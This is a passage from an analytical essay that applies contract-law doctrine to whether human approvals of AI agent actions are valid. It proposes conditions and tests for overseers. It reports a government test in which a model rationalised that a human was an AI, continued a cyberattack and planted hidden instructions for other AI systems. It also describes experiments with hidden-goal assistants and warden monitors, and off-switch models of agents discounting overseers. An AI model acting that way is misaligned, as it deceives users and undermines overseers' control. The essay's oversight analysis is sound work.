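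The model's justifications were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, but human programmers who use that agent keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task, though they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

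They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fabricated, and Anthropic's newer models often suspected an alignment test, so these models could behave differently in real use.

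The model's beliefs matter much less to the validity of an approval than they would to a court deciding whether anyone had committed a wrong. The fake reviewer would have misled the maintainer just as much if the model had sincerely believed the maintainer was a simulation. For deployers, the experiments show that asking an agent whether its request would hurt anyone is a poor safeguard, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly and then proceed anyway. A written prohibition worked much better, though not every time.

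### What makes advice independent?

The usual protection against undue influence is independent advice, meaning advice from a competent source that has no stake in the answer and knows the relevant facts. *Etridge* sets out how a bank should arrange it. The bank writes to the wife directly, explains why it wants a solicitor's confirmation, and asks her to choose the solicitor. It gives the solicitor the purpose of the loan, the husband's existing debts, and the amount and terms of the new borrowing. If it suspects that the husband has misled her, it must also tell the solicitor.

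The solicitor then meets her without her husband. He explains in plain language what the documents mean and how serious the risks are, including the risk of losing her home. He must make clear that she has a choice, and he may confirm his advice to the bank only if she wants to go ahead. He generally cannot veto an unwise decision, but he should refuse to act if it is glaringly obvious that she is being grievously wronged.

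These are minimum steps, and the House of Lords kept them cheap so that families could still borrow against their homes. The solicitor may be the husband's own, as long as he has no conflict of interest. The bank can normally rely on the solicitor's confirmation that he advised the wife, even if he advised her badly, in which case she has to sue him. A deployer that copied this rule could accept a certificate that the overseer had been advised, even if the overseer was still confused.

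*Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1929) sets a stricter standard for the quality of the advice. An elderly woman in Singapore who could not read had given nearly all her property to a nephew who managed her affairs. The lawyer who explained the deed to her acted honestly, but he didn't know that it covered almost everything she owned, and he didn't tell her that it would be safer to leave the property to her nephew in her will. The Privy Council set the gift aside. It held that independent advice isn't the only way to rebut the presumption, but anyone who relies on advice must show that the adviser knew the relevant circumstances and advised as a competent and honest person would if acting solely for the giver.

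An adviser who saw only the agent's message about the £48,000 payment would be in that lawyer's position. The message was clear but didn't reveal that the new account number came from a strange email address, so the adviser would need the independent record of where the details came from. He should also mention safer ways to reach the same goal, such as paying the supplier's old account, or hiding duplicate records for a month before deleting them.

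Recommending independent advice may not be enough. In *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1997), a junior employee had mortgaged her flat to secure her employer's overdraft, with no limit on her liability. The bank's solicitors had urged her to get independent advice, but she declined. The Court of Appeal set the mortgage aside because the terms were so bad for her that the bank should have made sure she got advice. A line on an approval screen that recommends consulting the security team has the same weakness, particularly when the overseer's employer wants the work done.

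### A second model as adviser

A second model could advise every overseer, which would be impractical for a solicitor. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with the help of an AI, which was honest in two of them and had a hidden goal in the other two. Half the participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them warnings that the first model never saw. The warden couldn't block anything.

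The model achieved its hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without the warden and 30.4 per cent with it.

| Decision | What the model secretly wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A poorer fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points |
| File access | Permission to read and change the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
| Board pitch | A bold strategy that might pay less | 38 points |
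| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (could be chance) |

The file-access test is the closest to a real approval request. A coding agent helping to set up a website asked for permissions along the way. A website project doesn't need access to someone's entire home folder, and the warden warned one participant that such access was unnecessary and a serious security risk. This is the kind of advice needed under *Inche Noriah*, because it compares the permission with what the task requires.

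The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success fell by an average of 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring test, it wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment test, it sometimes flagged sound advice about expected returns as suspicious. Success fell less in the file-access test, where the warden flagged an honest request to read the website's own folder. Participants who hesitated usually offered narrower access, such as uploading the particular files, which let the work continue.

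The 8.6 points would matter a lot in normal use, when most requests are honest. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 requests come from an agent with a hidden goal. At the experiment's average rates, a warden on all of them would prevent 3 or 4 bad decisions and about 860 good ones. The warden would be worthwhile only if a bad decision did roughly 245 times as much harm as the loss of a good one. That might be true if the bad decision emptied a bank account, but it is unlikely if it only spoiled a spreadsheet.

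*Etridge* suggests a solution. Banks have to arrange a solicitor only for customers whose situation puts the bank on inquiry. A deployer could similarly bring in the warden only when a request needs explaining, for example because it seeks far more access than the task needs. This would miss harmful requests that look routine, but it would spare the overseer hundreds of false alarms, which she would probably learn to ignore.

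It's less clear whether a warden is independent. In the experiment with people, Google developed both the warden and the model it monitored. The warden was the weaker of the two, which is encouraging because a deployer may not have an adviser as capable as its agent. In separate simulations, where AI models replaced the users, weak wardens cut the adversary's success from 34.7 to 13.5 per cent, and wardens as strong as the adversary cut it to 10.8 per cent. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

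In the simulations, the adversary succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its warning than when it only said that the conversation was risky. A red label on an approval request may therefore be much less effective than two sentences about what is wrong with the request, although Wachowiak and colleagues haven't yet tested this on people.

A warden that reads only the conversation, like the lawyer in *Inche Noriah*, lacks facts from outside it. It can detect guilt, flattery or an excessive request, but it can't detect a false invoice unless someone gives it the records. Because the warden is also an AI system that reads what the agent writes, an agent could attack it with hidden instructions like those Mythos 5 planted for other AI systems during AISI's test.

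### Advice that comes too late

Even with the warden, people did what the adversary wanted in nearly a third of cases. Some may have gone ahead despite good advice, and the law doesn't automatically treat such a decision as free.

In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), an Australian case, a woman had moved from the Middle East to marry a wealthy property developer she had met online. She had almost no money and depended on him for her right to stay in the country. Eleven days before the wedding, after her family had flown in, he told her there would be no wedding unless she signed an agreement limiting what she would receive if they separated. An independent solicitor told her the terms were terrible and she shouldn't sign. She signed four days before the wedding, and signed a similar agreement soon afterwards, again against the solicitor's advice.

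The High Court of Australia set both agreements aside. Five of the seven judges upheld the trial judge's finding of undue influence, and all seven found unconscionable conduct, a separate ground. She had understood the advice but didn't believe she could act on it. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls likewise observed that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's influence when she enters it.

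Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve switching off a login check so that a product can launch at nine. Her director has told her that whoever delays the launch will lose their place on the team. A security reviewer then tells her to refuse and explains why, but she approves at ten to nine. The reviewer's advice did not remove the threat, which came from the deployer's own management. The log would still look like a model of informed consent, because it would contain an independent warning, evidence that she read it, and her approval.

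If she had approved because she had tested the change herself and thought the reviewer was wrong, her disagreement with the reviewer would be no reason to doubt the approval. The log would look much the same in both cases, so the deployer would have to find out what she expected to happen to her if she refused, and whether she could have postponed the launch without asking the director who had threatened her.

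## When does an unfair request undo an approval?

The judges in *Thorne v Kennedy* also relied on unconscionability, a legal ground for refusing to enforce a bargain that someone obtained from a person at a serious disadvantage, usually on unfair terms. In a passage quoted in the High Court of Australia's *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), Justice Deane explained that undue influence concerns the quality of the weaker party's consent, while unconscionable dealing concerns the conduct of the stronger party who wants to enforce the deal or keep its benefits. A court can therefore find unconscionable dealing even if the weaker party made up her own mind.

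The finance manager may likewise have felt no pressure when she approved the request. The request could still have been unfair, because one button approved both the new bank details and the payment. No court seems to have applied unconscionability to an AI agent's request, and an approval isn't a contract, so the cases apply only by analogy.

### The stereo

Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a furniture store in Washington, D.C. An obscure clause in the printed contracts spread each payment across everything she had bought there, so she owed something on every item until she had paid for them all. By April 1962 she had reduced her debt to $164. The store then sold her a $514.95 stereo, although the back of the contract showed that she received $218 a month from the government, on which she supported seven children. She soon defaulted, and the store tried to take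 back everything she had bought since December 1957.

The lower court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help Williams. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit held in *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965) that courts could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. One relevant question was whether Williams had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms, or whether the store had hidden them in fine print. The court sent the case back for findings of fact without deciding whether her contracts were unconscionable. A dissenting judge thought she had understood her position exactly, and urged caution because many people on welfare need credit.

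An agent's request can work like the store's clause. Suppose a user has given her agent access to her calendar, photos and email over several months, and the agent now asks to connect a recipe app. If her approval also gives the app all the earlier permissions, a trivial decision puts all of that data at risk.

### What the bank manager knew

In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), a couple had guaranteed their son's debts. According to Australian Contract Law's account of the case, the bank's manager came to their home to have them sign a mortgage and didn't explain it. *Unconscionability*, a lecture by the Federal Court of Australia's then chief justice, describes the couple as Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and formal education. A majority of the High Court set the guarantee aside, according to a later article on the case by Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson.

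The couple were at a "special disadvantage", meaning something seriously affected their ability to judge their own best interests. Age, illness, poverty and the lack of an explanation where one is necessary can all have this effect. A healthy, well-educated overseer could be at the same kind of disadvantage if nobody tells her what a script will do.

The bank also had to know about the disadvantage. Justice Mason found it inconceivable that the manager had not considered this possibility, because the couple's questions had shown how little they understood. Justice Deane wrote that the manager "simply closed his eyes", and treated such wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. Similarly, if an overseer asks whether a command affects the live website, the agent merely repeats its request, and she then approves it, the deployer has a record that she didn't understand what she approved.

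### Unfair procedure and unfair terms

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020) describes a case in which Mr Heller, who delivered food for UberEats, had to click to accept a long standard contract that he could not negotiate. The contract required him to take any dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court. *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*, a commentary by the law firm Lerners, adds that the arbitration would take place in the Netherlands and he would have to pay US$14,500 up front.

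The majority found the clause unconscionable because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was improvident, meaning it unduly benefited the stronger party or harmed the weaker one. The unfairness doesn't have to be gross, and Girgis (2020) notes that courts judge it as of when the contract was made, not by later events. Bargaining power can also be unequal because only one side understands what the terms will do, according to the law blog post *Unconscionable* (2020). This is common with agents, since the deployer may know much more than the overseer about what a permission allows.

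Law360 Canada's *SCC Uber decision provides clear guidance on unconscionability* explains that Canadian courts had disagreed about whether the stronger party must knowingly exploit the other's weakness. The Supreme Court's two-part test doesn't require this. A deployer that had never thought about its overseers' position might therefore have acted unconscionably under the Canadian test but not the Australian one.

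Californian courts distinguish procedural unfairness, such as pressure or hidden terms, from substantive unfairness, meaning harsh or one-sided terms. A court needs to find both kinds, but under a "sliding scale", a lot of one can make up for little of the other. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc* (2000), in which employees had signed an agreement that sent their claims against their employer to arbitration but left the employer free to take its own claims to court. The law review article *Sliding Scales of Justice?* calls the case arguably the most influential source of the sliding scale in other states. In *Xing v. Winn Inc* (2025), the California Court of Appeal restated the rule that more oppressive terms require less evidence of unfair procedure.

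The more control a request would give the AI, the less it takes to make the request unfair. A request to rename a folder doesn't become unfair because it was the fortieth that afternoon, but a request for permanent control of the company's website may be unfair if its wording is even slightly misleading. An overseer can still knowingly grant very broad access if the wording is clear and she has time to think.

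### Two sealed envelopes

The case most relevant to approval logs is the High Court of Australia's *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd* (2022), in which a lender had paperwork showing that the borrower had received independent advice.

Jeffrey Stubbings had about A$530,000 of equity in two mortgaged houses near Melbourne. He wanted to buy a third property to live in, but he was unemployed, had no regular income and could not calculate interest. After a bank turned him down, an intermediary helped him get two loans through a law firm that acted for private lenders. The loans totalled almost A$1.2 million, with interest of more than A$10,000 a month. Officially the borrower was a company he owned, which had no assets and had never traded, and he guaranteed its debts with all three properties. This arrangement was meant to keep the loans outside Australia's consumer credit rules. After fees, he had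 A$6,959 left. The company defaulted in the third month.

The partner at the law firm who arranged the loans never dealt with Stubbings. The intermediary took Stubbings to the firm's offices to collect documents but told him to wait in the car. The partner assumed that Stubbings had no income, because otherwise he would have gone to a bank. The partner also knew that the loans were dangerous for Stubbings, and deliberately didn't ask about his finances.

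The firm did require two certificates, which the partner had drafted. The intermediary gave Stubbings two sealed envelopes, one for a solicitor and one for an accountant, and told him to get the documents signed and bring them back. Stubbings visited both on the same day. One certificate contained questions for Stubbings, such as whether he understood the consequences of default, and the solicitor wrote in the answers himself. The accountant certified that he had explained the financial risks to the company, and stated that the loan was for setting up and expanding a business. Stubbings testified that the accountant met with him for about 15 minutes and asked him no questions.

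Victoria's Court of Appeal ruled for the lenders because it thought the certificates meant the partner did not have to inquire further. The High Court disagreed. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Keane and Gleeson observed that nothing in the certificates suggested that Stubbings had considered how he would pay the interest. They thought a court could infer that the certificates were "window dressing". In any case, the certificates could not negate what the partner already knew. Using them while deliberately avoiding the facts might even be evidence of an intention to exploit Stubbings.

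Justice Steward noted that the partner suspected Stubbings had no income, yet neither certificate dealt with whether Stubbings or his company could afford the loans. The trial judge had also doubted that the two advisers were independent, because the partner believed they would be paid only if the loans went ahead.

Justice Gordon considered the whole system of lending and thought the partner had designed it to "immunise" the lenders against learning anything that might make a loan unenforceable. She found that the system breached a financial services statute, under which a system of conduct can be unconscionable even if nobody identifies a particular person it has harmed.

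*Stubbings* suggests that a signature offers little protection against a danger that the party relying on it already suspects and that the document doesn't address. This would limit the reliance on certificates that *Etridge* allows, though the court did not condemn all certificates of advice, or all lending based on the value of a borrower's property. The same limit would make sense for approvals.

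### Clicks as certificates

Suppose an insurer's AI agent proposes cancelling policies for non-payment. For each one, a clerk has to tick a box that reads "I have reviewed this cancellation and understand its effect." She receives 400 a day, and the insurer's software shows that she spends an average of four seconds on each. A family loses its cover because the agent missed a bank transfer, and the insurer cites her tick as proof that a human reviewed the cancellation.

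The insurer wrote the statement it is relying on and uses the same one for every customer. The statement doesn't mention the main risk, that the customer has in fact paid. The insurer also knows from its own records that the clerk could hardly have checked. By the reasoning in *Stubbings*, her tick doesn't cancel out that knowledge.

If the insurer responded by no longer recording how long she spends, it would be in much the same position as the law firm. So would a deployer that suspects its reviewers approve everything and avoids testing them because it doesn't want a record of the result. A small business that has never thought of testing its reviewers is less blameworthy, though its records may be no better as evidence.

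A more useful record would address the particular risk. For example, the clerk could look up the date of the customer's last payment in the bank records and enter it. But if the software let her copy the date from the agent's summary, she would be doing little more than Stubbings's solicitor did when he wrote "yes" beside each question.

### The gambler

Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at the Crown casino in Melbourne between June 2005 and August 2006. Crown had offered him rebates on his losses and transport on its corporate jet. The trial judge accepted that he had a serious gambling problem, but the High Court of Australia rejected his claim that Crown had exploited it.

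The court found that Kakavas could look after his own interests. He had stayed away from the casino for months at a time, negotiated terms with Crown and sometimes left with his winnings. Even if he found it hard to stop once he started gambling, he was calm when he decided to go. Crown also lacked the required knowledge, because its staff saw him as a confident, successful businessman. The judges said a court can intervene only if the stronger party had a "predatory state of mind", and that indifference to the other person's interests isn't enough. A law journal note, also called *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013), questions whether the doctrine should be limited to such naked exploitation.

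The first part of this reasoning applies well to private users. Suppose a designer reads a clear warning and lets her agent buy any stock photo under £20. She could cancel the permission whenever she liked, so a £600 bill at the end of the month doesn't show that the request was unfair. An appointed reviewer is in a different position, because her employer requires her to work through the queue.

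Requiring a predatory state of mind seems too strict for approvals, and the Canadian test is a better model. Kakavas wanted a court to make Crown give back money, so there was a good reason to require serious wrongdoing. A deployer that checks approvals before an agent acts would lose much less by disregarding one, since it could usually fix the request and ask again. The deployer's good intentions may reduce its blame, but they don't make a misleading request fair.

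### Features of an unfair request

The cases suggest five features to look for in an approval request. The agent or the deployer can cause each of them.

| Feature | How the agent might cause it | How the deployer might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A risky item bundled with routine ones | It puts a new payee in a batch of 30 regular payments | Its screen offers only "Approve all" |
| Scope wider than the task | It asks for a whole mailbox to find one receipt | Its software can grant access only to everything or nothing |
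| False urgency | It invents a deadline | It displays a countdown although nothing depends on the time |
| Refusal made costly | It keeps rewording and resending a refused request | It ranks reviewers by how many requests they clear |
| A queue too long to read | It splits one job into 200 requests | It sends one reviewer the requests of 50 agents |

Separating every item would solve the bundling problem but make the queue longer. A reasonable compromise is to group items only if an overseer would have no reason to accept one and refuse another. Thirty payments to familiar suppliers could share one approval button, but the payment to the new payee needs its own.

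Scope mostly concerns substance. A deployer can judge scope by comparing the permission with what the task requires at the time, whether or not the agent later misuses the permission. The other features mainly concern procedure, although bundling can also make the terms worse, as it did for Williams.

Real urgency doesn't make a request unfair, and the consequences of refusing don't always make it unfair either. Australian Contract Law's *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* describes a couple who needed to sell their business, largely because their daughter was ill, and were in a weak bargaining position with their landlords. The trial judge found that their situation put them at a special disadvantage, but the High Court held by four to one that it did not. If refusing an agent's request would delay a product launch, the delay may simply be a fact that the overseer has to weigh, but a penalty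 that her manager adds for refusing is different.

For the long queue, a recent Californian case offers a useful rule. Evangelina Fuentes, who was applying for a job at a car dealership, signed an arbitration agreement in tiny print. Seyfarth's *California High Court Says Contract Illegibility Warrants Increased Substantive Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court treated the illegible print as a procedural fault only. It could not turn fair terms into unfair ones, but it was a reason to examine the terms closely. A deployer that finds an unreadable queue could do the same by re-examining the riskiest approvals first. (If the overseer read nothing, she may not have authorised even the harmless requests, but that is a separate defect.)

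An overseer who faces a false deadline is in the same position whether the agent invented it or the deployer's software displayed it. The cause matters mainly for deciding how to fix the problem. A deployer can remove a countdown or change how it ranks its staff, but to catch an agent that invents deadlines or asks for too much, it needs independent checks on what the agent writes.

The deployer shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the AI agent. In *Stubbings*, the lenders were responsible for the conduct of the partner who acted for them. Justice Steward did not attribute the intermediary's knowledge to the lenders, however, because the intermediary was not legally their agent. An AI agent that a company selects, instructs and connects to its own systems is much more like the partner than the intermediary, even if another company built it.

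### When somebody else bears the loss

Williams, the Amadios and Stubbings all stood to lose their own property, but an overseer's approval might put only other people's property at risk. Suppose a letting agency's AI agent asks a property manager to approve uploading 60 applicants' bank statements to a free website that detects forgeries. The agency saves an afternoon's work, while the applicants bear almost all the risk. If terms are unfair only when they are bad for the person who agrees, this request counts as fair.

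The property manager's choice affects the welfare of 60 applicants, so the usual reason for letting people make bad bargains, that they affect only themselves, doesn't apply. A footnote in the D.C. Circuit's judgment in *Williams* quotes Justice Holmes, who wrote in 1901 that courts were increasingly reluctant to interfere with people's contracts "so long as they interfere with no one's welfare but their own".

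Still, a loss to an outsider doesn't always make a request unfair. If the manager approves a switch to a cheaper cleaning company, the old one loses business it had no right to keep. A better test is whether the action exposes outsiders to a risk that the task doesn't require and that the deployer or overseer has a duty to protect them from. The applicants supplied their statements for a limited purpose, and the agency could check them on its own computers.

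A manager can have the authority to approve a request that still treats the applicants badly, because a company may allow its staff to share some personal data with outside services. One could object that this is a question of standing, since the manager can't give away the applicants' privacy, but that would settle the matter only if she had no authority to share the statements.

Contract law is a poor guide to who may complain, because the weaker party to a bargain is normally the one who asks a court to set it aside. The property manager may never want to challenge her approval, and the applicants may never learn that she approved anything. Justice Gordon's approach is more helpful because she examined the lenders' system as a whole. The letting agency's system could be unfair if its approval screen never mentions the applicants, even if none of their bank statements has leaked.

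## What test of validity follows, and who should apply it?

The letting agency's property manager may have had the authority to share the applicants' bank statements, but the request was still unfair to them. Other approvals fail because the overseer lacked authority, or because nobody told her an important fact. A deployer that wants to rely on an approval therefore has to check several conditions.

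The six conditions below combine ideas from medical ethics, contract law and experiments on reviewers. No court or regulator seems to have adopted them as a test.

1. The overseer has standing to permit every part of the action. A deployer can show this with an up-to-date register of who may approve what, and with logins that people don't share.
2. She has the capacity to make this decision now. The evidence could be her recent results on test requests of the same kind, the number of requests she had already answered that day and, for the most serious actions, her own explanation of what will happen.
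3. She knows the material facts, and they come from a source other than the agent. The deployer needs a copy of what was on her screen and an independent record that supports each statement.
4. She is free from improper influence, or has independent advice to counter it. The deployer should keep the agent's messages to her, the adviser's reasons and the records the adviser saw.
5. The request is fair, and she has a real option to refuse. An auditor can compare the permission with what the task requires, and look for past refusals that actually stopped an action.
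6. The action matches what she approved. Software can show this by comparing the final command, and any files it uses, with a stored copy of the version she saw.

All six have to hold. An overseer who understands a request perfectly still can't approve it if she lacks the authority.

Other writers have arrived at parts of this list. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a formal theory of consent and coordination, acknowledges that a recorded authorisation doesn't show that the act was informed, competent, uncoerced, revocable or chosen from acceptable options. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a checklist for reviewing agent systems, and one item is whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intent. It reports that most deployments can't yet give a satisfactory answer. For the fifth condition, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*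 (2026) suggests looking at how good reviewers' overrides are, how often they escalate a case, and whether they could change the outcome. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice.

### The £48,000 payment

The finance manager's approval fails the first condition, because only the procurement team could change the supplier's bank details. The company's register would have shown this.

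Nobody knows whether she had the capacity to decide. She clicked late on a Thursday night, and the company had never given her a test request. The company could have asked her what would happen if the new account belonged to someone else. If she had replied that the bank would return the money, the company would have learned that she didn't understand the risk.

The third condition clearly fails, because the request left out the unfamiliar email address and the missing phone call to the supplier.

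Influence is harder to judge. The agent's point about the eleven earlier payments falsely reassured her, whether or not it was meant to mislead her. Her bonus for closing the accounts by Friday was an ordinary incentive, but it probably made a bad argument easier to accept. She also had no independent adviser.

The request was also unfair, because one button covered both the new account and the payment. The sixth condition probably holds, since the company seems to have paid the amount shown on her screen into the account shown there.

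The approval therefore fails three conditions, and the company can't show that it met two others.

A valid version might take a quarter of an hour of two people's time. On Friday morning, the procurement team receives a request about the bank details alone, with the email attached. An officer rings the supplier on the number in last year's contract. If the supplier confirms the change, the manager gets a separate request to pay the £48,000. This request shows who confirmed the account and when, and lets her pay, refuse or wait until Monday.

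### What an approval is worth

Suppose one in 200 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, and the company can't recover the money. Before anyone looks at the request, the expected loss is £48,000 ÷ 200, or £240.

How far an approval lowers the expected loss depends on the overseer's approval ratio. At 0.89, the rough figure for Anthropic's testers, the expected loss on an approved payment is still about £214. At 0.28, the ratio for volunteers who used the Ledger screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, it is about £68. Neither group was made up of finance managers checking real payments, so the figures only indicate the scale of the difference. Ringing the supplier would probably be better value than either approval, because a call costs a few pounds and would expose most frauds of this kind.

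The same arithmetic shows when a deployer shouldn't ask for approval. At the same odds, a £50 payment carries an expected loss of 25p. The Ledger volunteers took about 33 seconds over each decision, which would cost 28p if an overseer earned £30 an hour. The company would do better to give the agent a standing approval for small payments, with a limit on the total.

A deployer should therefore require more evidence that an approval is valid when the action could do more harm or would be harder to undo. Some doctors use a similar sliding scale, requiring stronger evidence of a patient's capacity when the decision is riskier. Software can easily check standing and matching for every request, but people have to spend time checking the other four conditions.

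| Possible harm | Example | What the deployer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Renaming a folder | A standing approval that covers the action |
| Serious or hard to undo | Paying £48,000 to a new account | Facts from an independent record, a separate request for each risky item, and recent test results for the overseer |
| Severe and permanent | Erasing the only copy of a charity's tenant records | All of the above, the overseer's own explanation, advice from someone who has seen the record, and a delay before the action |

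*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes extra confirmation for a similar set of actions, including irreversible transfers, changes to security settings, messages that materially affect other people, and deletion of important data. The harm from several of these is hard to value in money. Expected loss is also a poor guide when one bad outcome could bankrupt the company, so a deployer should be stricter in those cases than expected loss alone would justify.

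### Test requests

A deployer can check how well its overseers review requests by adding harmless test requests to their queues. For example, the software could send the finance manager a request to pay an account whose number came from an unknown email address. If she approved it, the software would discard the payment and show her what she had missed.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar measure for the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model. The companies would report how often their staff override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. The paper cites a trial in which people chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. As precedents, it cites American airport security, which projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and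 American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI companies' internal agents.

Suppose the manager refuses 20 test requests out of 20. She may still miss some bad requests, because a less than perfect reviewer can have a good run. If she caught 86 per cent of such requests on average, her chance of catching all 20 would be 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 5 per cent. With a lower catch rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least about 86 per cent of requests like these. In general, for a perfect score on n tests:

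lowest catch rate supported with 95 per cent confidence = 0.05^(1/n)

If she had missed one of the 20, the figure would drop to about 78 per cent. To support a catch rate of 95 per cent, she would need 59 refusals in 59 tests, and to support 99 per cent she would need 299 in 299. At one test per working day, 59 tests would take about three months and 299 would take more than a year.

A manager who refused everything would also get a perfect score, so the company needs to know how many good requests she approves. If she approves 95 per cent of them and catches at least 86 per cent of the bad ones, her approval ratio is at most 0.14 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.15. The expected loss on the £48,000 payment would then be about £35.

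These figures apply only to requests that resemble the tests. Catching twenty versions of the same trick shows only that she can spot that trick, and tests at ten in the morning show little about how well she reviews on a Thursday night. The tests also have to look real. Airport screeners in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) rated a sample of the projected threat images, and 24 per cent had a flaw. A screener who learns to spot the flaws could score well and still miss a real weapon. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how many real problems reviewers catch.

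### Who judges the overseer?

The agent often has the most information about an overseer's state of mind, since it can see how fast she answers and whether she contradicts herself. But an agent that rates its overseer's competence could use a low rating to discount her refusal.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting. If she sometimes gets it wrong, the robot has to compare what it could learn from her answer with the harm that a wrong answer could do:

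advantage of waiting = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the human, p(U) is the probability that she allows it, and E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the average result of asking her, and the second is the best the robot could do without asking.

Suppose the agent's goal is to save the company money, and paying the supplier on time avoids a £300 late fee. Paying without asking carries a 1 in 200 chance of losing £48,000, so the company gains £58.50 on average. The table shows what the company would gain if the agent asked each of three different overseers.

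| Overseer | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Average result of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 0% | £298.50 |
| Similar to Anthropic's testers | 97% | 86.4% | about £82 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | about £29 |

An agent that followed this calculation would ask the first two overseers but pay without asking the third. It would even ask someone as inattentive as Anthropic's testers if her time cost less than about £24. But an agent that wrongly concluded that its overseer was answering at random would have a reason to ignore her.

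Later papers found other reasons why an agent might not defer to a human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that whether the agent defers depends on its confidence in its own decision as well as in the human's. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an agent facing an imperfectly rational human has to be uncertain about what she wants, or it will disable its off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an agent can have reasons not to defer if it and the human each see only part of the situation. These reasons disappear if she is rational and sees everything the agent sees. An independent record on the approval screen therefore helps the overseer decide and makes it easier to justify having the agent accept her decision.

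These are simple models, and today's language models don't normally work through such a formula before each action, but language models can still reach convenient conclusions about people. During the British government's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 decided that a human maintainer was probably an AI and continued its attack.

The agent can report signs of confusion, but somebody else should decide what follows from them. Software outside the agent's control can check standing and matching. A team that doesn't depend on the agent's output can run the test requests and set the overseers' workloads. (Private users need no such team, but their agent's developer is responsible for giving them a fair and clear request.)

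The deployer benefits if an approval counts as valid, so it shouldn't make the final decision on validity either. Pistillo and colleagues want government assessors or other independent parties to examine what AI companies report about their own oversight. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), audits under laws such as the EU AI Act are likely to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether overseers are effective, which take considerable expertise. A checklist could be enough for standing and matching, but an auditor would have to test overseers to find out whether they understand what they approve.

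### A doubtful yes and a doubtful no

Doubts about an overseer's state of mind can justify stopping or delaying an action, but never overriding a refusal. If the finance manager approves the payment but seems confused, the software should hold it and ask her again later, or ask someone else. If she refuses, the agent may not pay, even if she seems confused. It can ask another person with the same authority, as long as it tells that person she refused.

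The main reason, as with the charity's database officer, is that an agent needs permission to act but not to wait. If a confused overseer refuses a request, the rule stays in force, but an approval would appear to lift it.

The losses from a mistake usually support the same conclusion. At the rates in the table for Anthropic's testers, a refusal would raise the chance of fraud from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 45. Ignoring the refusal would mean an expected loss of about £1,070, while respecting it would cost at most the £300 late fee. So even a fairly inattentive overseer's refusal is worth obeying here.

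The rule also means that an agent gains nothing by rating its overseer incompetent. If a low rating could turn a refusal into permission, training that rewarded finished tasks might teach agents to give overseers low ratings.

Some developers already build in a version of this asymmetry. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to be more careful with instructions that unlock new behaviour than with those that ask for restraint. For example, a user might paste in a message that supposedly comes from the company running the service. If the message tells Claude not to swear, Claude can obey, because it would follow the same instruction from the user. If the message gives it new freedoms, it should be wary. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* also erred towards restraint. When the researchers let it block actions, it blocked those it lacked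 the evidence to judge as well as those it judged to be violations.

A refusal must be defined by its effect, not by the button's label. Suppose the agent asks "Shall I keep this payment on hold?" and the manager clicks No. If the software treats this as permission to pay, the agent has obtained an approval through its phrasing of the question. The payment should go out only if she has clearly permitted it, however the question was worded.

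### When waiting also does harm

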